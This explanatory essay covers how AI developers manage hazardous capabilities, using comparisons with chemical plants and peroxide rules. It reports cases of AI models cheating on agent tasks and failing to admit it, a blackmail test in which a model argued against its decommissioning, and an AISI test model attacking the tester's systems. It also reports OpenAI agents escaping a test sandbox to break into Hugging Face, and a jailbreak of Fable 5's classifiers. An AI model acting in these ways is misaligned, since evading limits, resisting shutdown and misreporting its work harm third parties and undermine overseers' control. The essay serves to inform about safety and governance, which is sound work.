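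A harmful tendency may be separable from a model's capabilities in principle and still be hard to remove, because nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. A chemist who leaves methyl isocyanate out of a process knows that none will turn up later, but developers can't be that sure a tendency is gone after they try to train it out of a model.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

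If cheating came with capability, the strongest models would cheat most. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of the models, with the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures as InternetUA reports them.

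| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the most advanced models on the list cheat the least, so capability does not make cheating inevitable. OpenAI's models tend to cheat at similar rates to one another, as do Anthropic's, which suggests that training matters a good deal. Google's models differ widely, but the two newer-generation models cheat much less than the older one.

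The figures can't show that capability reduces cheating either. Companies with the money to build strong models can also spend more on safety training, so stronger models may cheat less because of that training rather than their capability. A weaker model may cheat more because it cannot do the task honestly. A stronger one may behave better because it notices that it is being tested, or it may cheat in ways that the tester misses. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking, so he plants shortcuts in the tasks that software can detect a model taking.

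The definition of cheating also affects the ranking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary, though it could equally be carelessness. Faisal adds that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, a model would have 125 runs, and 0.8 percent would be a single run. There may have been more runs, but the gap between 0.8 and 1.1 percent probably means little, unlike the gap between either of them and 50 percent.

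Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result on harder tasks, in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, using methods such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer that ran the test. The institute found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training have a large influence. Its figures are minimums, because it counted attempts with an AI monitor that may have missed some. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, because they did not reliably admit to cheating. They also described it as wrong less than half the time.

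Even if models cheated at a constant rate, the risk would grow as they became more capable, since a more capable model can do more harm each time it cheats. NIST also warns that more capable models may find new ways to cheat. They may also become harder to monitor. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

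### Persuasion

Persuasion falls between a capability and a tendency. A health service might want a persuasive AI model to encourage vaccination, while a fraudster might want one to cheat people of their savings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than even elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in written conversations. Developers need to know whether this ability comes with general capability or from choices they could make differently.

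*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much talking with AI models changed people's political views, using 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had no persuasive conversation. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month after the conversation.

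Larger models were moderately more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 percentage points. Post-training could have a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They taught a separate AI model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, then had the persuading model generate at least twelve replies at every turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

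On this evidence, a developer can keep most of a model's general capability without making it an especially strong persuader. But anyone can download a small model and make it more persuasive. One developer's restraint does not remove that hazard, just as DuPont's process at La Porte did not remove the MIC stored at Institute.

Models are also persuasive partly because they can recall many relevant facts in seconds, an ability that users want in a research assistant. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which made models 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

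Accuracy suffered as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimate that a model designed in every respect to persuade would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, while the average was 5.6 claims with 16 percent inaccurate. That works out at

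22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 false claims, against 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9.

The persuasive effect rises by about 70 percent, and the number of falsehoods rises sevenfold.

The models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from their false claims. When the researchers told one large model to invent information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Another training method, copying the most successful earlier conversations, raised accuracy by nearly 5 points with no significant change in persuasiveness. It may therefore be possible to build a persuasive model that makes fewer false claims, which would be useful to a health service. But it would work just as well for someone spreading propaganda, so the hazard of mass persuasion would remain.

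All of this evidence comes from paid participants who had agreed to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such conversations in ordinary life.

### Persistence and self-preservation

People who use an agent to fix a website want it to keep trying when its first attempt fails. But an agent that never gives up may treat a locked account as another error to work around. If persistence and rule-breaking are the same property, a developer cannot train away rule-breaking without also losing persistence.

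A broader version of this argument concerns self-preservation. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care, because it can't win games while it is off. He argued that it would also try to gain resources and prevent anyone from changing its goal, for similar reasons. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off. Neither robot would have to fear death to resist being switched off, because staying in operation is useful for almost any goal.

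Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed the idea mathematically in 2021. In his 2023 essay *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts quotes them as finding that the best strategies tend to seek power when an agent can be shut down. Suppose, for example, that shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on leaves 99 others within reach, and a goal ranks all 100 at random. The chance that the best outcome requires staying on is then 99 in 100.

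But developers do not choose goals at random, and training does not produce perfect strategies. The result applies to most possible goals, but a developer needs only one that does not favour resistance and a way to instil it. The blackmail tests are some evidence that training can do this. Before extra training, Sonnet 4 sometimes wrote that it had to act because decommissioning would end its ability to serve its assigned goal. After the advice training, a model in the same scenario still had the goal and could see how blackmail would serve it, but judged blackmail a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepted the decommissioning decision as legitimate.

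Russell's own answer is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues consider a robot that might take an action worth either +10 or −10 to its owner. Suppose the robot puts the chance of +10 at 60 percent. It has three options:

- act at once, worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- switch itself off, worth 0;
- let the owner decide, worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner will stop a harmful action.

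In the off-switch game, a robot that is uncertain about what its owner wants does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off. This advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain that it knows best, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. The game shows that competence need not lead to self-preservation, but it isn't evidence of how current models behave, because nobody has shown that they have this kind of uncertainty.

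For everyday persistence, it is useful to distinguish faults from deliberate restrictions. A missing piece of software is a fault, and the owner wants the agent to get past it. A login page that refuses the agent may be a restriction somebody chose to set. An agent that tries ten repairs for the fault but stops at the login page keeps all the persistence its owner wanted, except on tasks it could finish only by breaking in. But faults and restrictions can look alike, and telling them apart takes some competence, because the agent has to understand who set a restriction and why.

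AISI misconfigured a security test so that it had no honest solution. The model being tested kept looking for other ways in, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A model willing to report that the task was impossible would have been both safer and more useful to AISI.

Such cases suggest that persistence and rule-breaking are separate properties that both come from training that rewards finishing the task and rarely rewards stopping for a good reason. Gray Swan's low scores support this, because those agents completed work without cheating much. The incidents on real websites, which came from one of the companies with the lowest cheating rates, show that developers have not yet reliably separated the two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic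 (evhub, 2025) judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

### Harm before release

The AISI incident took place during a test, on a system the public was not using. In July 2026, a similar test reached a real target. InternetUA reports that OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The experiment harmed Hugging Face even though the company was not its customer.

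Korzekwa had foreseen this kind of problem in general terms three years earlier. Many proposals for regulating AI, he wrote, follow the pattern of product safety, in which a company develops a product, tests it, and releases it if it passes. That works for a car with a faulty brake line, which endangers the public only once it is on the road. It fails for advanced AI, he argued, because testing cannot yet establish that a model is safe, and because a model can do serious harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

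Korzekwa cites a simulated robot that people trained to grasp an object by rating videos of its attempts. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. He also argues that an advanced system may seek influence outside the environment its developer intended, perhaps by deceiving staff or exploiting flaws in the hardware. A rule requiring approval before the finished model is sold would come too late to prevent this. Korzekwa thinks product rules may still be useful alongside others. He offers no full alternative, but says that any policy should recognise that the danger to the public begins during development.

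The people who died at Bhopal lived near a pesticide factory, and no inspection of the finished pesticide could have protected them. Governments therefore regulate what happens inside chemical plants as well as what the plants sell. Korzekwa's argument counts against treating AI only as a product, but it fits process safety well, because a developer's training runs and tests, like the operations of a chemical plant, can put the public at risk before anything goes on sale.

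The comparison fails in one respect. Bayer knew its tank held MIC and how far the gas could travel, but an AI developer learns what a new model can do, and what it tends to do, largely by running it. The tests that might reveal a dangerous tendency are therefore also among the first times it can do harm.

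## Managing a capability that cannot be removed

Like a company that sells gasoline, an AI developer cannot remove a hazard that comes from the very property its customers want. It can still choose:

- who gets the capability;
- which requests the model serves;
- what form the answers take;
- whether to release the model at all.

Governments already control some hazardous chemicals in these ways. The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 covers substances that people could use to make explosives at home, including hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach and disinfectant. Anyone may buy a solution of up to 12 percent. Members of the public need a licence for a stronger one, and no country may license them for more than 35 percent. A farm or factory that needs a stronger solution for its work can buy it after showing the seller what its business is. Sellers may refuse a suspicious order and must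 report it within 24 hours. Most households lose little, because the weak solution also disinfects.

An AI developer usually runs the model on its own computers and receives every request, so it can judge each use as well as each buyer, whereas a shop that sells peroxide cannot see what its customers do with it at home. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights.

### One model, two products

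In April 2026 Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely because of its ability to exploit software flaws. About 40 organisations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). On June 9 the company released a successor as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic says both use the same underlying model, and it charged the same price for them. They differ in their safeguards, some of which the company lifted for Mythos 5 so that its users could do security work.

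Fable 5 handles a request as follows:

1. Classifiers check the request for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. They also look for attempted jailbreaks.
2. If they detect nothing, Fable 5 answers. The classifiers can still stop it if the answer looks harmful.
3. If they do detect something, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead.
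4. The user sees a notice that the switch has happened.

Falling back to a weaker model is gentler than refusing, because a person with a harmless question still gets an answer. But it reduces the hazard only if the fallback model is worse at the dangerous task. By September Anthropic had a newer fallback, Claude Opus 5, and used it for biology requests. When the company tested Fable 5.1, the next version of Fable, it still sent security requests to Opus 4.8, which seems wise because Opus 5 is much better at writing exploits.

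In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive security tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with attacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. A bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful answers instead of one. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly to use that it can catch the attacker first. To do this, it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, since an attacker may spread a project over many requests that look harmless one at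 a time.

### Why the classifiers block harmless requests

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (plainly harmless) to 100 (plainly dangerous). A request for a working attack scores 80, and a programmer's question about a faulty login page scores 45. If the developer blocks everything above 70, the programmer gets an answer, but so does an attacker who rewords the request to lower its score to 60. If the developer blocks everything above 40, both the reworded request and the programmer's question are blocked.

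The range between 40 and 70 is a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company knew that most requests in the margin were harmless but still made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Most successful jailbreaks would then reach only the margin and reveal nothing dangerous. In Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

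The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic has not said how many of those sessions involved real misuse, but the share was probably tiny. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and the classifiers catch every one. If they trigger in 5 percent of sessions, then out of a million sessions they send 50,000 to the weaker model, and 100 of those are attempts at misuse. The other 499 of every 500 sessions sent to the weaker model involve no misuse.

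Many users' experiences also differed widely from the average. Someone planning a budget might never have seen a fallback, whereas a biologist would have seen them constantly, because Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models, so a biologist had little reason to buy it.

Anthropic could have delayed the release until its classifiers were more accurate. It estimated that the delay would have lasted weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who had no interest in viruses or exploits.

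### The June suspension

Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government responded with export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, as The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

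The order took effect at once, and Anthropic, which sold to the public, had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. A restriction on who may buy a product depends on the seller's ability to identify the buyer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

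On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began.

Anthropic argues that the bypass revealed nothing special. It says that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it adds that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the government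 shut down a model for doing something that people could do with other models throughout the suspension. But officials had to judge the report within days of the release, and there was no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a system for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same.

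To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic also trained a stricter classifier. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Programmers face this inconvenience even though, according to Anthropic, the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

### Narrowing the restrictions

In August Anthropic reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. With expert advice, it rewrote the written rules that teach its biology classifier which requests to allow, described the harmless cases in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and at the end of the month its *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that biologists and chemists would have to keep using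 Opus models.

Anthropic loosened the security restrictions next. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* tells programmers using its coding tool to expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session than with Fable 5. Part of that drop came from a policy change that let the public use the model to find software flaws but not to write exploits for them, so the figure does not show how much more accurate the classifiers had become. General progress in AI had closed the gap between those two skills in Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was now using controls outside the model to separate them again. The public still could not use the model for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

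Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, their scores give a rough idea of what the safeguards cost. On a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1, with its public safeguards switched on, scored 55.8 percent. The relative loss is

(60.9 − 55.8) ÷ 60.9 ≈ 8 percent.

The safeguards would therefore be acceptable to a customer whose tolerable loss e is 10 percent, but not to one whose limit is 5 percent. Some of the difference may be due to chance. The loss also depends on the work. A report writer may lose nothing, while a penetration tester may lose all of Fable's advantage over Opus.

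The arrangement was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable is open to all users, while Mythos is available by application to organisations working in security or biomedical research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likewise describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, as the only difference between the two.

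### Vetted users

Trusted access means offering a restricted capability only to approved users. It is the closest AI equivalent to selling strong peroxide only to businesses that need it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three levels.

| Level | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
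| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants prove their identity and describe their work. For Red Team Access, a company with its own testing team must also document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of the team's skill. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level.

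No level permits extortion, mass destruction of data or interference in elections. An older version of the rules, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, explains that almost nobody has an honest reason to write ransomware, so verifying a user's identity would not make the request acceptable. But defenders have reasons to write exploits, so the user's identity matters for those requests.

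Vetting works less well as the number of approved users grows. Suppose 1,000 organisations have access, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing control of an account to a criminal. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Anthropic sets conditions on the buyer's security. Organisations with Defense Access have had to replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. The EU's rules on peroxide put less of this burden on the buyer, but a drum of peroxide can't be copied or used from another continent, as an access key can.

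OpenAI has a similar system, which in April was open to more people than Anthropic's. Users who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work. In August the company divided its Daybreak programme into two levels, Blue for defence and Red for advanced research and checking exploits. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the Red level's GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 percent of requests for advanced security work in testing, compared with 2 percent for the Blue level's version and 1.5 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol.

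Blue members may have gained less than they expected. Axios reports that they receive GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level security guardrails. If so, those guardrails caused hardly any of the refusals, and most must have come from the model's own training. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes the Blue version as having system-level safeguards, which would explain the 2 percent more simply. The magazine also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically for security tasks, so Red members get a different model from the public's, whereas Mythos users get the public's model with different safeguards.

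Google has restricted a security model too. In April 2025 it offered the experimental Sec-Gemini v1 to selected organisations and professionals for research.

### Patches and alerts instead of direct access

A developer can also give customers the results of a dangerous capability without letting them direct it. In August 2026 Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code. The customer chooses the code, and Mythos 5 returns a description of each flaw, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested repair. The product gives the customer no way to ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. A person has to approve every repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says other security companies will build the model into their products in the same way.

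Supplying patches instead of access to the model resembles selling the pesticide aldicarb as granules. It removes more of the hazard, though, because the granules still contain the poison, while a patch does not contain a model that can write attacks. A company that only wants its flaws repaired could get most of the benefit from patches, but it could not use the model to explore questions such as whether an attacker could combine two minor flaws.

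A list of flaws can still help an attacker. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw. A criminal who learned of a new flaw from a scan could take the description to another model or a skilled programmer. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but anyone can download an open-source program and scan it, so the product still depends on some control over who uses it. The drug-discovery company's toxicity predictor posed the same difficulty.

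The verification programme applies the same idea to firms that serve other companies. A security firm may use Claude for a client if its own staff run the model, review the work and hand over only the finished result. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model.

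Google DeepMind announced a comparable system, CodeMender, in October 2025. It writes patches for open-source software, and at launch the company's researchers reviewed each patch before sending it to the project's maintainers.

### Keeping a model back

Bayer ended the hazard from its aldicarb by stopping production, and an AI developer can likewise decide not to sell a model. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra after safety tests found that its hacking abilities had reached the level the company calls critical. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had reached only the level below, "High", to vetted users. The delay to Astra was temporary, and in October AFP reported that an engineer had used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

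Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but the developer still has it. A thief could steal the weights, or the developer could cause harm while testing the model, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios, two OpenAI employees told a security conference that the agents had set up a message board and left notes there about flaws that later helped them get in. Bayer's decision to stop making aldicarb was a more complete solution, because a company that ends production and uses up its stock has none left to leak.

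Withholding a model also denies it to every honest user. That loss is small for some capabilities. Few people need help making a pathogen spread more easily, so a developer that cannot remove this skill or reliably block requests for it has a strong reason to delay release. The loss is greater for skill at finding software flaws, because the organisations that would go without it include hospitals and banks that criminals are already attacking.

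### Who is excluded and who decides

Any approval system favours applicants who are easy to approve. An individual can get Defense Access with a passport and a phone, but cannot apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers, which excludes a skilled pair who started last month. Mythos 5.1 was at first released only to a set of American organisations. Nationality is a poor measure of who needs help, since a hospital in Kenya runs much of the same software as one in Ohio and may have fewer people to protect it. Governments consider nationality because they want to keep the capability from hostile states.

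Critics have also objected to how companies make these decisions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly limited the model's usefulness for some AI research. Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Secrecy has the practical advantage of not showing attackers which wordings the classifier catches. When the fallback is visible, they can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. But if the company may weaken answers without saying so, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the answer was weakened on purpose. The limits on AI research and distillation also protect Anthropic from competitors. The company has given safety reasons for limiting distillation, since a copied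 model might have no safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily check how much the commercial reasons counted.

The EU's limits on peroxide avoid some of these problems. Legislators set them in public, and every seller must apply the same ones. Anthropic, by contrast, writes its own programme's rules and may withdraw a user's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The US government has a say over some users, and in June it overrode the company altogether. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a transparent process for government involvement in releases. Legislation is slow, however, and Anthropic changed its restrictions in July, August and September. Lawmakers could more easily set procedures, such as a right to appeal a refusal, than decide which requests a classifier should block.

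### When others have the same capability

Restrictions on one model lose much of their value once people can get the same capability elsewhere. Anthropic says it limited the release of Mythos Preview to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit-writing, which gives a rough idea of how long a head start defenders had. Suppose they repair a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. After seven months, about 48 percent (0.9⁷) are left. If giving more defenders access doubles the monthly rate to a fifth, about 21 percent (0.8⁷) are left. New software also brings new flaws, so the number never falls to zero. However, each additional user makes a leak more likely, and a leak would end the head start early. In April, OpenAI responded to this tradeoff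 with broader access and Anthropic with narrower access, and neither company has published figures that would show which worked better.

Rivals have already matched some of what Anthropic restricted. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the Amazon findings, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, usually publishes its models' weights. Blocking this kind of security work in Fable 5 therefore could not have kept a determined attacker from doing it. The findings were only routine work, however, so reproducing them does not show that Kimi could match Mythos 5 at its best.

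Distillation may help rivals catch up faster, and Anthropic has made it harder with each version of Fable. That slows copying but does not stop another company from developing the same skills independently. If these skills arise from general training, any sufficiently capable model may acquire them, even if its developer did not intend it.

The EU can enforce its peroxide limits even though many factories make peroxide, because the law applies to every shop. Governments could similarly require every company that offers a powerful model to vet its users. But people who download a model's weights can run it on their own computers, with no seller to check who they are or what they ask. Defenders then have to make software harder to attack. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in usage credits for repairing open-source programs. Many of these programs are maintained by volunteers who lack the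 time or money to make the repairs themselves.
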